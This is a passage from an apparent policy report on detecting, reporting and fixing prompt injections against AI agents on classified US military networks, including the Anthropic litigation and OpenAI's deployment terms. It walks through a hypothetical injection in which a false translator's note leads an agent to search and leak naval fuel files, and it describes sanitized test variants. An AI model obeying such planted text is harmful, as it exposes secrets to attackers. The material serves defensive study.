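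The government's record did not explain how Anthropic could reach a deployed model, and the evidence that models are static also contradicted the idea of drift. Judge Lin treated the government's shifting explanations as one sign that the official reasons were a pretext. She found no articulable basis for suspecting that Anthropic would sabotage its product, and noted that many defence IT vendors could try to slip unwanted functions into an update. She held the designation unlawful.

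The claim about poisoned updates is nevertheless technically plausible, for Anthropic and for every other vendor. Vendors deliver better resistance to prompt injection through new model weights, and a dishonest vendor, or an intruder in an honest vendor's systems, could hide a flaw in those weights. Testing before deployment reduces this risk but can miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. A department that distrusts its vendor therefore has a reason to accept new models rarely and examine them slowly, which keeps older, less resistant models in service for longer.

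### The appeals court's ruling

In September, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the department's other designation of Anthropic (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026).

The statute in that case covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product, maliciously add functions to it, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that Anthropic argued the words "sabotage" and "maliciously" limited the whole definition to people with bad motives. The majority disagreed and held that Anthropic manipulated Claude's design and operation by training it not to perform certain tasks. The statute in Judge Lin's case has a narrower definition that requires an adversary.

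Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might use Claude's design to block functions the department considered necessary and contractually authorized. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" and had "no quarrel" with the conclusions of the California case. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk.

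The two rulings do not conflict on the technical facts. The majority's reported reasoning concerns what Anthropic trains into a model before delivery, so it does not revive the claim that the company can interfere with a model already in use.

The ruling could make vendors cautious even about changes meant to help, because the majority considered what a supplier does to a product's function and set aside the supplier's reasons. A model trained to resist commands in documents may also reject a genuine order, since armed forces send orders as documents too. The department presumably wants resistance to prompt injection, so a court might well treat it differently from a ban on certain missions. Vendors would still be sensible to agree such changes with the department beforehand and record what the changes do.

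The ruling may not last. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, which the government opposes. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes Anthropic's complaint that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the department may continue removing Claude.

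### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI says it kept much more control. Its post *Our agreement with the Department of War* (28 February 2026, updated 2 March) describes a cloud-only deployment with a safety stack that OpenAI runs. The company says it will be "running and updating classifiers", that cleared OpenAI engineers will help the government, and that cleared safety and alignment researchers will be "in the loop". It also claims full discretion over the safety stack and says it will not provide models without safety training.

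If the arrangement works as described, OpenAI could respond to some new attacks without replacing the model, for instance by adding a classifier that recognizes planted text imitating the model's own reasoning. But according to the post, the classifiers are meant to verify that the department observes three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. Planted text in a supplier's report that caused an agent to leak a convoy schedule would not breach any of these limits. OpenAI may also run injection classifiers on the classified system, but the post doesn't mention any.

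The contract language that OpenAI published does not help much here. The quoted clauses deal with lawful use, human control of weapons, private information and surveillance. None of them covers logs, classifiers, updates or the role of OpenAI's staff, for which the only public source is the company's own summary. Several facts that matter for defence against injections are therefore not public:

- whether prompts, alerts or other logs ever leave the enclave
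- whether OpenAI staff can read them inside it
- who approves a classifier update, and how long approval takes
- whether a classifier can block an action or only record it.

OpenAI says the design lets it "independently verify" that its limits hold, which presumably requires someone at the company to see some of the classifiers' output. But cleared employees could review that output inside the enclave and send nothing to their colleagues outside. The people who train OpenAI's next model might then learn no more about an attack than their counterparts at Anthropic would.

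It is also unclear how OpenAI's "full discretion" fits with the authorization to operate, because a new classifier changes the configuration that the authorizing official approved. Perhaps OpenAI decides which safety stack to offer, and the official decides whether to run it. In that case OpenAI could refuse to provide a model without its classifiers but could not install an urgent update on its own. A continuous authorization might let it install updates faster.

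The agreement excludes some of the places where this help would be most useful. It does not cover edge devices, meaning hardware in the field, because OpenAI feared that someone could use a model there to power autonomous weapons. It probably does not cover a server aboard a ship. The March update also records the department's assurance that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, will not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement, which excludes many of the analysts whose job is to read text written by outsiders. The post predates the department's May 2026 agreements for secret and top-secret networks, and the terms may have changed since.

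Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the safety layer that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed "safety theater" and described much of their messaging as "straight up lies". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California took these remarks from a press article that claimed to publish an internal memo of 27 February, and its order gives no technical argument for either. The memo is dated a day before OpenAI published its description, and Amodei was writing about a competitor within hours of the Pentagon saying it would cut ties with Anthropic. The memo is evidence of what he thought of the deal, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI's classifiers work.

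In its post, OpenAI similarly accused other AI companies, without naming them, of reducing or removing their guardrails in national security work and relying mainly on usage policies. The court's findings partly support this accusation in the case of Claude Gov, because its monitor cannot intervene and Anthropic has no technical means to enforce its usage policy. But Anthropic also trains its models to behave more reliably, and that protection stays in the weights after delivery. Neither company has published how often planted instructions succeed in its classified deployment.

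### Models the customer runs alone

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. Once an administrator has copied the weights into an enclave, the developer cannot change them or see how anyone uses them. The customer holds all the logs and can add any classifier it likes. It can also retrain the model, which it normally can't do with a commercial model. Nvidia, one of the companies in the May agreements, publishes open-weight models under the name Nemotron.

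Safety components often come separately from the model. Meta, for example, released Prompt Guard, a small classifier for jailbreaks and prompt injections, as a separate download from its Llama models. Llama Guard, another Meta classifier, detects harmful content. An administrator who copied only the main model into an enclave would get neither classifier. One who added only Llama Guard might wrongly believe that the system could filter out planted instructions. The customer also has to notice when a new version exists, decide whether it is better and bring it in.

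Open weights also help attackers. An adversary who learns which open-weight model a unit uses can test draft injections on an exact copy, which is more useful than practising on a different model. The adversary may still not know the system prompt, the tools or the extra filters the unit has added, so the customer has good reason to keep those private.

Defenders can also practise on their own copy of the system. A unit with enough computers can run an attack hundreds of times, measure how often it succeeds and train a classifier on the results, without showing the attack to a company. But few of the two- or three-person teams that look after isolated machines will have the time or the expertise.

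Some vendors also sell closed models that run on hardware at the customer's premises. Google Distributed Cloud, which can run Google's Gemini models, has an air-gapped version that works without a connection to Google or the internet. Google, a partner company or the customer may operate the equipment, so an evaluator cannot tell from the product's name who can read the logs. If the customer operates it, the customer controls the records and decides when to install updates, but still depends on Google for a better version of Gemini.

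A filter that protects a model in the vendor's public cloud may be a separate service, so buyers should not assume that the isolated version includes it. Before approving an isolated system, an official needs a list of the installed components and their version numbers. The list should identify which component, if any, checks retrieved documents for instructions and which checks the agent's actions. It should also specify whether the vendor releases filter updates separately or only with a new version of the whole product. If filter updates come only with new versions, a small change to a filter may have to wait for a much larger package.

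### Reasons to keep the vendor out

Prompts can reveal secrets even when they contain no classified documents. An analyst who asks for everything known about a particular bridge discloses an interest in it. Even a list of timestamped risk scores might show when a headquarters became unusually busy. A vendor that collected such records from many units would attract foreign intelligence services, and the department would depend on the vendor's security to protect the records. Giving security clearances to only a few of the vendor's employees limits who can read the records, but someone still has to decide which records those employees need.

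Commanders also worry that a vendor could hold a veto over operations. In his memo, Michael accused Anthropic of seeking one through its contract terms. He later said that Anthropic's leaders told the department at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a software supplier about Claude's use in an operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic sought any control over operational decisions beyond its usage policies. Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to the operation.

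The underlying concern is reasonable even if the accusation against Anthropic was weak. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer is not neutral, since he also filed a brief supporting the government in the appeals court. But a commander planning an operation does need to know that the software will work during it. That need applies to security filters as well as usage policies. If an injection classifier mistook an urgent field report for an attack, it could withhold the report from the people who needed it. If only the vendor could adjust the classifier, they would have to wait for the vendor to fix it.

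In April, the appeals court gave weight to a related concern when it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's comparison of a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company with judges managing how the department obtains vital AI technology during a war.

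A fast delivery route for fixes carries the same danger as a new set of weights, since an intruder in the vendor's systems could use it to weaken a classifier. The danger exists whatever the vendor's politics or intentions. Keeping the vendor away from the running system and inspecting everything it supplies is an ordinary precaution for a network that holds secrets.

### What excluding the vendor costs

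Attackers can still reach a classified deployment that excludes the vendor, but the deployment loses the organization that can usually compare what many customers receive. If three commands each received one copy of a poisoned report, they would have to compare logs with one another to see the pattern, or send the logs to a central team with permission to see them all.

The vendor loses the most visibility into attacks written specifically for military systems. If criminals use an injection against thousands of office workers, the vendor will probably learn of it from commercial customers, and the next model may resist it even if no classified user reports it. An injection disguised as a convoy report might never appear on a commercial service. Unless someone inside the enclave discovers it and finds a way to pass on the details, the vendor will train the next model without knowing about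 it.

The Anthropic dispute may also discourage vendors from asking for more access. Anthropic's best answer to the charge that it could interfere with military operations was that it could not see or change its deployed models. A vendor that ran live classifiers inside the enclave could not give that answer in a similar dispute with the department. Cleared staff who could read the alerts would help the vendor defend the system, but would also make it harder to prove that the vendor had no influence over it.

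A customer can let a vendor see suspected attacks without letting it change the system. The vendor's cleared employees could examine suspected injections inside the enclave, while the customer's administrators installed every update and the customer's official approved each one. This would not satisfy someone who objects to any outsider reading prompts, and fixes would still be slower than on a commercial service. But it would give the vendor's engineers a chance to learn about attacks they could not have found anywhere else.

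## Detecting an injection inside the enclave and reporting it

When a vendor can't monitor a classified deployment, the people who run it have to do so themselves. They need to notice when an agent does something its user did not ask for, find the text that caused it, and work out whom they are allowed to tell. This work may fall to a system administrator and a security analyst who have never dealt with a prompt injection.

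### What to record

An ordinary server log might show that an account searched a folder at 10:14. To recognize an injection, an investigator also needs to know what the user had asked for and what the agent had just read. If the local team doesn't log both, there is probably no other record of them.

| Record | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| The user's request and the system prompt | They show what the agent was supposed to do |
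| Each source document, its origin and the text that the software extracted from it | The extracted text includes white type and anything else a person looking at the page would miss |
| Everything the model had in its context at each step, in order | An action may depend on several documents, or on the order in which the agent read them |
| Tool calls, with their results and the account used | They show what the agent searched, opened, changed or sent |
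| Classifier scores, with the classifier's version and alert threshold | They show whether the classifier missed the text or a person missed the alert |
| Model version and sampling settings, which control how much responses vary between runs | A different version might ignore the same text |
| The final output and its recipients | They show how far the damage has spread |

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, advised organizations on 30 November 2026 to gather their logs on a separate, tamper-protected platform, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. CISA was warning about attackers who use AI agents to break into networks, but the advice also suits prompt injection, because a hijacked agent with permission to write files might be able to alter its own logs.

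Logs this complete are sensitive because they gather prompts and extracts from secret files across many offices. The engineer who understands the model may have no need to know the intelligence in them. A team can reduce this problem by showing its analysts only tool calls and scores at first, and unlocking the full context when an alert justifies it.

### What a security team may miss

A security operations centre monitors an organization's networks for intrusions. Its tools detect malware, stolen passwords and unusual traffic, but an injection may involve none of these. An agent hijacked by an injection may use a tool it has permission to use, from its usual server, during working hours. If it acts under the user's own account, the log may make the user look like a spy. The centre could then investigate an innocent user while the document containing the injection stays in the search index.

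Staff without AI experience could also attribute the odd search to an ordinary model error and close the case, since agents sometimes make pointless searches when nobody has attacked them. Or they may delete the suspicious file and restart the agent, which destroys the evidence. An injection that tells the agent to omit something from a summary is even harder to catch, because it produces no strange tool call. Someone would have to compare the summary with its sources.

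False alarms make real injections harder to find. Suppose the agents in an enclave read 20,000 documents a day and a classifier wrongly flags one in a thousand. The team would get about 600 false alarms a month, and an analyst would have to spot any real injection among them. The team may also have to piece together records from several systems. MeriTalk cites research by Elastic, a security software vendor, which found that two-thirds of security operations centres lose a full day each week consolidating data from disconnected tools.

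A small team can get a more reliable alarm from a canary, a decoy file that nobody has a reason to open. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists canaries among the methods that three US agencies suggested in October 2026 for detecting agents that stray outside their permitted area. If an agent opens a decoy folder of invented patrol schedules, the alert is probably worth investigating, but a canary only detects agents that open it.

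John Harmon, an Elastic vice-president and former National Security Agency analyst, told MeriTalk that AI agents could automate triage, the first sorting of alerts, while people kept control of critical decisions. But when an alert involves prompt injection, the triage agent has to read the suspicious text and may follow instructions in it, so an attacker could add an instruction to mark the alert as harmless. People would need to recheck a sample of the alerts the agent dismissed.

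Even a skilled team sees only its own network, so a team that catches an attack cannot tell whether it is a one-off experiment or part of a campaign. Suppose an attacker gets the same text into forty enclaves, and each enclave's team has a 5 per cent chance of noticing it. If those chances are independent, a central team that received alerts from all forty would have an 87 per cent chance of hearing about the attack at least once. It could then search the other thirty-nine enclaves for the same passage.

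### A hypothetical case

Suppose an intelligence analyst on a secret network asks an agent to summarize sixty foreign documents about a port expansion. One is a trade newsletter that her agency collected. Halfway down, a paragraph made to look like a translator's note contains an instruction to check related files on naval fuel stocks. The agent searches a shared drive for files on fuel stocks, opens two, and copies a sentence from one into the summary.

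A local rule compares each file query with the user's request and flags a search about fuel. The duty officer in the security operations centre phones the analyst, who confirms that she didn't ask for it. The call takes a minute and needs no AI expertise. The officer suspends the agent's session without deleting anything, saves the logs and finds out who has received the summary. Two colleagues inside the enclave have it, and nobody has sent it further. The attacker may have hoped that someone would pass it to a foreign partner.

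The officer needs authority to suspend a tool that a headquarters may be relying on. In its November alert, CISA recommended deciding in advance who is authorised to contain an attack and making sure security teams can preserve evidence quickly.

To reproduce the behaviour, an engineer loads the same model version in a separate test environment and replaces the real files with dummy files that have similar names. She replays the saved context sixty times, and the agent searches for fuel stocks in eighteen of the runs. She then removes the newsletter and runs the task sixty more times, and the agent never makes the search. If the newsletter were irrelevant and the agent still searched 30 per cent of the time, the chance of seeing no searches in sixty runs would be less than one in a billion.

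To isolate the planted text, the engineer removes half of the newsletter, tests again, and keeps halving the part that still triggers the search until only the translator's note is left. Halving can fail when two passages work only together, so she also keeps the whole document. She pastes the note into an unrelated text and finds that it still triggers the search. She then looks for the note in the enclave's document store, in both the original language and English because some agents may have read a machine translation, and finds two more copies of the newsletter in another office's files.

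A two-person team with one isolated server could not do all this without taking the server out of service. The team would have to preserve the evidence and send it to a better-equipped team cleared for the same material.

The engineer now has a working attack and wants to show it to the vendor, but the decision to release it isn't hers. The agency that collected the newsletter may control how others use it, and the analyst's command is responsible for protecting the task. A classification reviewer has to approve the exact contents before anything moves to a lower network. This checked movement of data between networks of different classification is called a cross-domain transfer.

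### How an unclassified passage becomes sensitive

The publisher may have posted the whole newsletter online, but the fact that a US agency collected that issue may still be secret. The agency's interest in the port and the presence of fuel files on the drive may be secret too. The agent's response could also be classified, since it shows how to manipulate a system on a secret network. Executive Order 13526, the US order on classified information, allows officials to classify a combination of unclassified facts if together they reveal something sensitive that they do not reveal separately.

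Releasing the exact wording could also reveal where the injection was found. An attacker could plant one version of the note on the newsletter's website and a slightly different one in copies sent to twenty subscribers. If one version later appeared in a vendor's research paper, the attacker would learn which copy had reached a US agency. The attacker could learn the same thing if a commercial filter began to block only one version. A reviewer may therefore have good reason to withhold the text even when anyone can read it on the internet.

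The engineer can avoid some of these disclosure restrictions by writing a replacement injection. She invents a bakery's newsletter and adds a translator's note with the same structure as the original, but with an instruction to look for recipes in an unrelated folder. If this version succeeds about as often as the original, she can show the vendor the technique without disclosing the source, the task or the target. If it rarely works, the original wording probably mattered, and she has to choose between sending a less useful report and asking for permission to release more.

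A sanitized report might contain:

- the method: a false translator's note in a document that the agent had to summarize
- the effect: an unrequested file search, after which the agent copied a result into its answer
- the exact model version and the versions of any classifiers
- the result of the tests: the replacement worked in 17 of 60 runs, and the input classifier did not raise an alert
- the complete bakery newsletter, which the vendor can use as a test
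- limits on who may read the report and when anyone may publish the technique.

A report to the vendor would leave out the original text, the subject of the task, the file names, the unit and the date. The model version is also sensitive, but the vendor can do little without it.

The vendor could first try the bakery newsletter on its newer models. If they ignore the note, the vendor may already have a fix that the enclave lacks. If they obey it, the vendor can write hundreds of variants and use them to train a model or classifier. It can also use a general description of the enclave's tools to build a similar test system. OpenAI says it did something comparable when it created custom test configurations in response to the UK AI Security Institute's results.

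The report would be much less useful for tracing the attacker, because without the original wording the vendor can't search its commercial traffic for the same note. The vendor may also fail to reproduce the attack if the attack depended on an unusual feature of the enclave's software that the engineer left out of the report.

A reviewer who has never seen a prompt injection may take weeks to review the first report. A command can save time by agreeing beforehand which report fields may leave the enclave, so the reviewer only has to check what the engineer wrote in them.

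### Where a report could go

By late 2026 no US body appeared to have announced a channel for military operators to submit classified reports of prompt injections. Several existing or proposed arrangements could carry part of the information.

| Channel | Who runs or proposes it | Can it take a classified report? |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared vendor engineers | OpenAI, in its agreement with the department | Probably, if they work inside the enclave |
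| Government model testers | The Commerce Department's testing centre and the NSA | Both have roles involving classified work, but neither has announced a route for operators' reports |
| AI playbook of January 2025 | CISA | It has no announced route for them |
| AI incident sharing | MITRE, a non-profit research organization | Not through its public website |
| AI information-sharing centre | The White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 | There is no public sign that it has opened |
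| Statistics without prompts | No prominent sponsor | That would depend on an agreement with each vendor |

### Cleared engineers

A cleared engineer from the vendor could read the original newsletter inside the enclave, so nobody would need to sanitize it before the first examination. OpenAI says its cleared safety researchers will "help improve systems over time". But the engineer could not describe the translator's note to uncleared colleagues, or write a training example modelled on it, until a reviewer approved the details for release.

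The objection to outsiders reading military prompts still applies, and an engineer who carries knowledge between a secret network and a company needs clear rules about what they may repeat from memory. In March 2026 OpenAI said the department planned a working group of AI companies, cloud providers and its own policy and operational staff. Such a group could agree on one report format for every vendor, but OpenAI described it as a forum on emerging capabilities, privacy and national security and did not mention incidents.

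### Government testers

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, has already passed a working attack to a vendor, in the ChatGPT Agent case. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name matches an executive order, described in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, that tells agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications.

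In May 2026 the centre signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* reports that the agreements support testing in classified environments, information-sharing and voluntary product improvements, and that evaluators from across government may take part. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. Its testers could in principle reproduce the port attack on a classified system, try the same note on several companies' models, and give each company a version it was allowed to see.

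The centre may be too weak to do this regularly. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the government had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political pressure could alter the centre's findings, while others think closeness to the president could bring it more money. A commander deciding whether to send it reports would also want to know who would answer them at weekends.

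The NSA has more experience with secret material. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency is also taking a key role in the government's voluntary model-testing programme, although its deputy director would not name the participating companies. The NSA both defends US national security systems and spies on foreign ones. A working injection could help it attack a foreign government's AI agents, which gives it a reason to withhold the technique from vendors. Its defensive staff would have a reason to disclose it.

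In October NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for AI incidents, including a request for reports to CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. The request covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies count an action as instructed if an adversary directed it, including through prompt injection. The request therefore doesn't supply the missing channel for reporting injections. In the port case, the agent followed the newsletter's instructions, so there was no control incident to report. The practices are also mainly for organizations that train or evaluate agents, though operators can apply them.

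The distinction makes sense for studying agents that exceed their orders on their own. It is awkward for the local team, which at first sees only an unexpected file search and can't classify it until someone finds the note. The team could report the search as an ordinary cybersecurity incident, but the incident form may have no place for the note's text or the model version.

### Incident-sharing schemes

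Much of the US discussion about sharing information on AI threats concerns what companies should tell the government or each other. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argued for such sharing by citing an AI-run attack that Anthropic caught through its own monitoring. A government operator of a classified system instead needs to tell a company about an attack the company can't see.

CISA's AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook of January 2025 is a voluntary guide to sharing information about AI incidents and flaws. A sanitized report could be shared under it, but CISA's position has since become less certain. Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that public discussion of the president's new AI task force had left the agency out. Experts told him that without CISA the group could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators. The agency has kept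 other work on AI security, including its part in the October practices.

MITRE's incident-sharing scheme offers the format closest to what the engineer would need. It uses STIX 2.1, a standard structure for exchanging information about cyber threats. MITRE (2024) considers it useful to share the affected AI components, the affected system and users, the attacker, and how the incident was detected. According to MITRE, anyone may submit a report through a public site, and a group of trusted contributors receives protected and anonymized data. In its plan for the following year, MITRE (2025) promised faster sharing and vulnerability reports that others could verify and reproduce.

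A unit could submit the bakery newsletter but not the original incident. Anonymity is also weaker for a military report than for a bank's. If only a few organizations run a particular model on closed networks, a contributor might guess the source from the model version and the tools alone. The unit could remove both details, but then the vendor would have trouble reproducing the attack.

The White House's AI Action Plan proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). An ISAC lets its members, usually from one industry, warn each other about threats. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the plan assigned the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the White House's cyber office to set up the new centre. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported that in February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, called the project an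 "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date.

An association of information-sharing groups launched a body called the AI-ISAC at the Kennedy Space Center in October 2025, according to EIN Presswire's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025). It is separate from the one the government planned, so an operator should check which one a document refers to.

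IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* welcomed the attention to threat sharing but argued for using existing centres instead of creating a new one. IT-ISAC, itself an existing centre for technology companies, has an obvious interest in that answer. But a new centre would help a classified operator only if it had cleared staff and a secure connection, and the public descriptions of the plan mention neither.

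The government has opened a different clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, which the Defense Department helps manage. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* says that Gold Eagle handles software vulnerabilities discovered by AI systems, while reports of active incidents go through existing channels. Gold Eagle might accept a report of a flaw that an AI tool found in the program connecting an agent to the shared drive. An injection written as a persuasive paragraph in a newsletter is a poor fit, because there may be no faulty code to patch.

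Companies also worry that a frank report could expose them to lawsuits or regulators. Errol Weiss, the chief security officer of the health industry's sharing centre, raised this concern about a new Homeland Security council for discussing threats. The council's charter omits the liability protections its predecessor gave participants, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share cyber threat information was due to expire in December 2026. Legal exposure matters less to a military unit than to the contractor that runs its servers, but the contractor may hold the logs.

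The reporting rules may change soon. On 12 November Emil Michael, who is also the task force's vice-chair, described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. To cover incidents that developers can't see, the standards would also have to let or require government operators to report.

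### Statistics without prompts

An enclave could send the vendor numbers instead of reports, such as the share of documents that each classifier flagged in a month. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Claude Gov's monitor records risk scores that Anthropic can't read, and such numbers could be calculated from those scores.

If the share of flagged documents rose from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent, the vendor would know that something had changed, but not whether the cause was an attack or a new collection of badly scanned files. Nor could the vendor use these statistics to train a model to recognize the translator's note. They are more useful for ordinary maintenance, such as showing that a classifier raises far more false alarms on military text than it did in the vendor's tests.

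The main objection to reporting numbers is that they can reveal activity, as timestamped risk scores would. Monthly totals, pooled across many enclaves and rounded, would disclose less, but they would arrive too late to help with an attack in progress, and rounding would hide one injection among 600,000 documents.

### The risk of disclosing a working attack

If a report is detailed enough to be useful, anyone who steals it can use the attack against the enclave until the enclave has a fix. The vendor can also reveal the attack by updating its commercial filter first, because outsiders can compare what the filter blocks before and after the update and work out what the new rule detects. They could then try the technique on systems that still lack the update, which may include the enclave that reported it.

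Keeping an injection secret denies it to other attackers, but not to the person who wrote it, who already knows that it might work. Secrecy also leaves other enclaves unaware of the injection and the vendor unable to start on a fix.

A command can limit the risk by choosing the order in which it tells people. In the port case, the other office with copies of the newsletter needs a warning the same day, over the classified channels that military units already use for ordinary cyber incidents. The vendor should get the bakery version as soon as a reviewer approves it, with an agreement on when it may change its public products. MITRE's contributors can wait until the enclaves have a fix.

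## Getting a fix authorized and installed

Suppose the vendor makes two fixes in response to the bakery newsletter. Within three weeks it retrains the classifier that scores incoming documents to catch false translator's notes. Four months later it releases a new model version that usually ignores them. Commercial customers get both automatically. On the analyst's secret network, staff have to work out whether the existing ATO covers each fix, test it, get any approval it needs and bring the files in. They could get the classifier through this process much faster than the model, because it changes less of the system the official approved.

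### Deciding whether a change is significant

US agencies manage security risk under NIST's Risk Management Framework, which the Defense Department applies through Instruction 8510.01. Staff choose and implement security controls for a system, assessors check them, and the authorizing official grants or refuses an authorization to operate (ATO). Once the system is running, each change may affect whether that decision still holds.

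NIST's guide to the framework, Special Publication 800-37, describes a significant change as one likely to have a substantive effect on a system's security or privacy, and gives upgraded applications and modified security controls as examples. After a significant change, the official may have to decide again whether to authorize the system. The system's staff can usually approve a lesser change after they analyse its effects and record it, a process called configuration management.

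The guide dates from 2018 and doesn't specify how to treat model weights, injection classifiers or system prompts. The table applies the guide's definition to each, but an authorizing official can be stricter.

| Change | What it can affect | Probable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| New pattern in an existing filter | Which documents the filter flags or blocks | Local approval |
| Retrained classifier | The same, but its mistakes are harder to predict | Local approval after tests, if its role and permissions stay the same |
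| System prompt | Potentially every answer | Local approval for one added rule, the official's review for a rewrite |
| Tool permissions | What a hijacked agent can do | Local approval to remove access, the official's review to add it |
| Replacement model | Every answer and action | New evaluation and approval |

Only the last row has direct evidence, which comes from the findings of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California about Claude. The other rows are inferences, because NIST's guide does not exempt classifiers or system prompts from a new authorization decision. Operators can change them only as far as the system's own authorization documents allow. If those documents cover "antivirus updates" but do not mention AI classifiers, a careful administrator will ask before installing a classifier update.

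A new attack can also reopen an authorization even if nobody has changed the system. Under NIST's guide, specific and credible information that someone is targeting the organization may call for a review. The port attack would probably qualify. A security team that wants a fix approved can cite this when asking the official to compare the new version with the one in service, which has a known weakness.

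### Testing the fix

The department and the cloud providers test a new Claude model by giving it prompts that resemble real work. They compare its behaviour with baselines and human responses, according to the court. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises the evaluation. The prompts may include planted instructions, but the court doesn't mention any.

Courtney (2026), a Navy engineering officer, warns in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that the department could approve a model that does its job well but is easy to attack. He notes that the department's manual for testing AI-enabled systems and the AI security framework ordered by Congress are being handled separately. He wants every programme to test models against adversarial attacks, including prompt injection, before they can pass. The defence act signed on 18 December 2025 required the department to write an AI security policy that addresses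 prompt injection within 180 days, by mid-June 2026. A separate framework for assessing models is not due until June 2027.

In the port case, the enclave's engineer can test the new model on the original attack, which the vendor has never seen. The vendor trained its fixes on the bakery newsletter, so the model might resist that copy and still follow the real translator's note. She replays the original task sixty times. If the agent never searches for fuel stocks, she can be 95 per cent confident that the note now works less than about 5 per cent of the time. She should also try a few reworded versions, since the attacker can reword the note too.

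The fix also must not disrupt ordinary work. To check this, she can run 10,000 harmless documents from the archive through the old and new versions of the classifier. If the old version flags 10 and the new one flags 30, false alarms would rise from 20 to 60 a day in an enclave that processes 20,000 documents daily. Raising the alert threshold would reduce false alarms but might let the translator's note through again.

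A replacement model needs a wider check, because everything it does may have changed. It might summarize maps badly, call the search tool in a format the local software rejects, or treat a genuine order as an injection. The engineer needs a set of past tasks with known good results, and must run each one several times because the model's answers vary. A unit that builds this set before the first update arrives can reuse it for every later one.

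### The authorizing official's decision

If the change needs a decision, the official receives an analysis of its effects, the test results, a list of remaining weaknesses and a plan for undoing it. The official can approve the change with conditions. For example, until the engineer has tested the agents that can write files, the new model might serve only those that can't.

Published estimates of how long an ATO takes vary widely. Courtney puts it at three to six months or longer in the Army, Navy and Air Force, but cites no data for the range. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said in mid-2026 that the process can take up to two years, by which time a model may be out of date (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). Both estimates describe ATOs in general and probably fit a new system better than a new filter in an approved one. The department doesn't appear to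 have published how long it takes to approve a filter update on a classified network.

One fix may also need several approvals. Courtney explains that an Army authorization for the enterprise network does not carry over to disconnected devices in the field, so each setting needs its own assessment. If the analyst's command runs the same model in a data centre and in a command vehicle, the data centre could be running the new version while approval for the vehicle is still pending.

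The department is trying out AI agents that automate parts of the ATO process. Stanley said generative AI could do many of the compliance tasks that now require people to type out "massive pages of documents". This could save weeks of writing, but somebody still has to run the tests and judge the results. Text planted in a vendor's submission could also target the agent that reads it, so an official shouldn't rely on the agent's summary alone.

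Courtney also suggests authorizing a whole platform, such as GenAI.mil, instead of each model on it. The platform would keep its own logs, access rules and document checks, and a new model would inherit them. Assessors would have less to examine for each new model, but they would still have to test its resistance to injections, which it can't inherit from the platform.

### Moving the fix into the enclave

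When a fix enters the enclave, reviewers worry mainly about what it might bring with it, because it reveals much less than an outgoing report, which might contain secrets. A typical cross-domain transfer could go as follows.

1. The vendor lists every file with its version number and its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. It signs the list with a private cryptographic key.
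2. An administrator on the unclassified side checks the signature and scans the files for malware.
3. A transfer device passes the files in one direction. Some of these devices, called data diodes, can't send anything back, so the sender doesn't know whether the files arrived intact.
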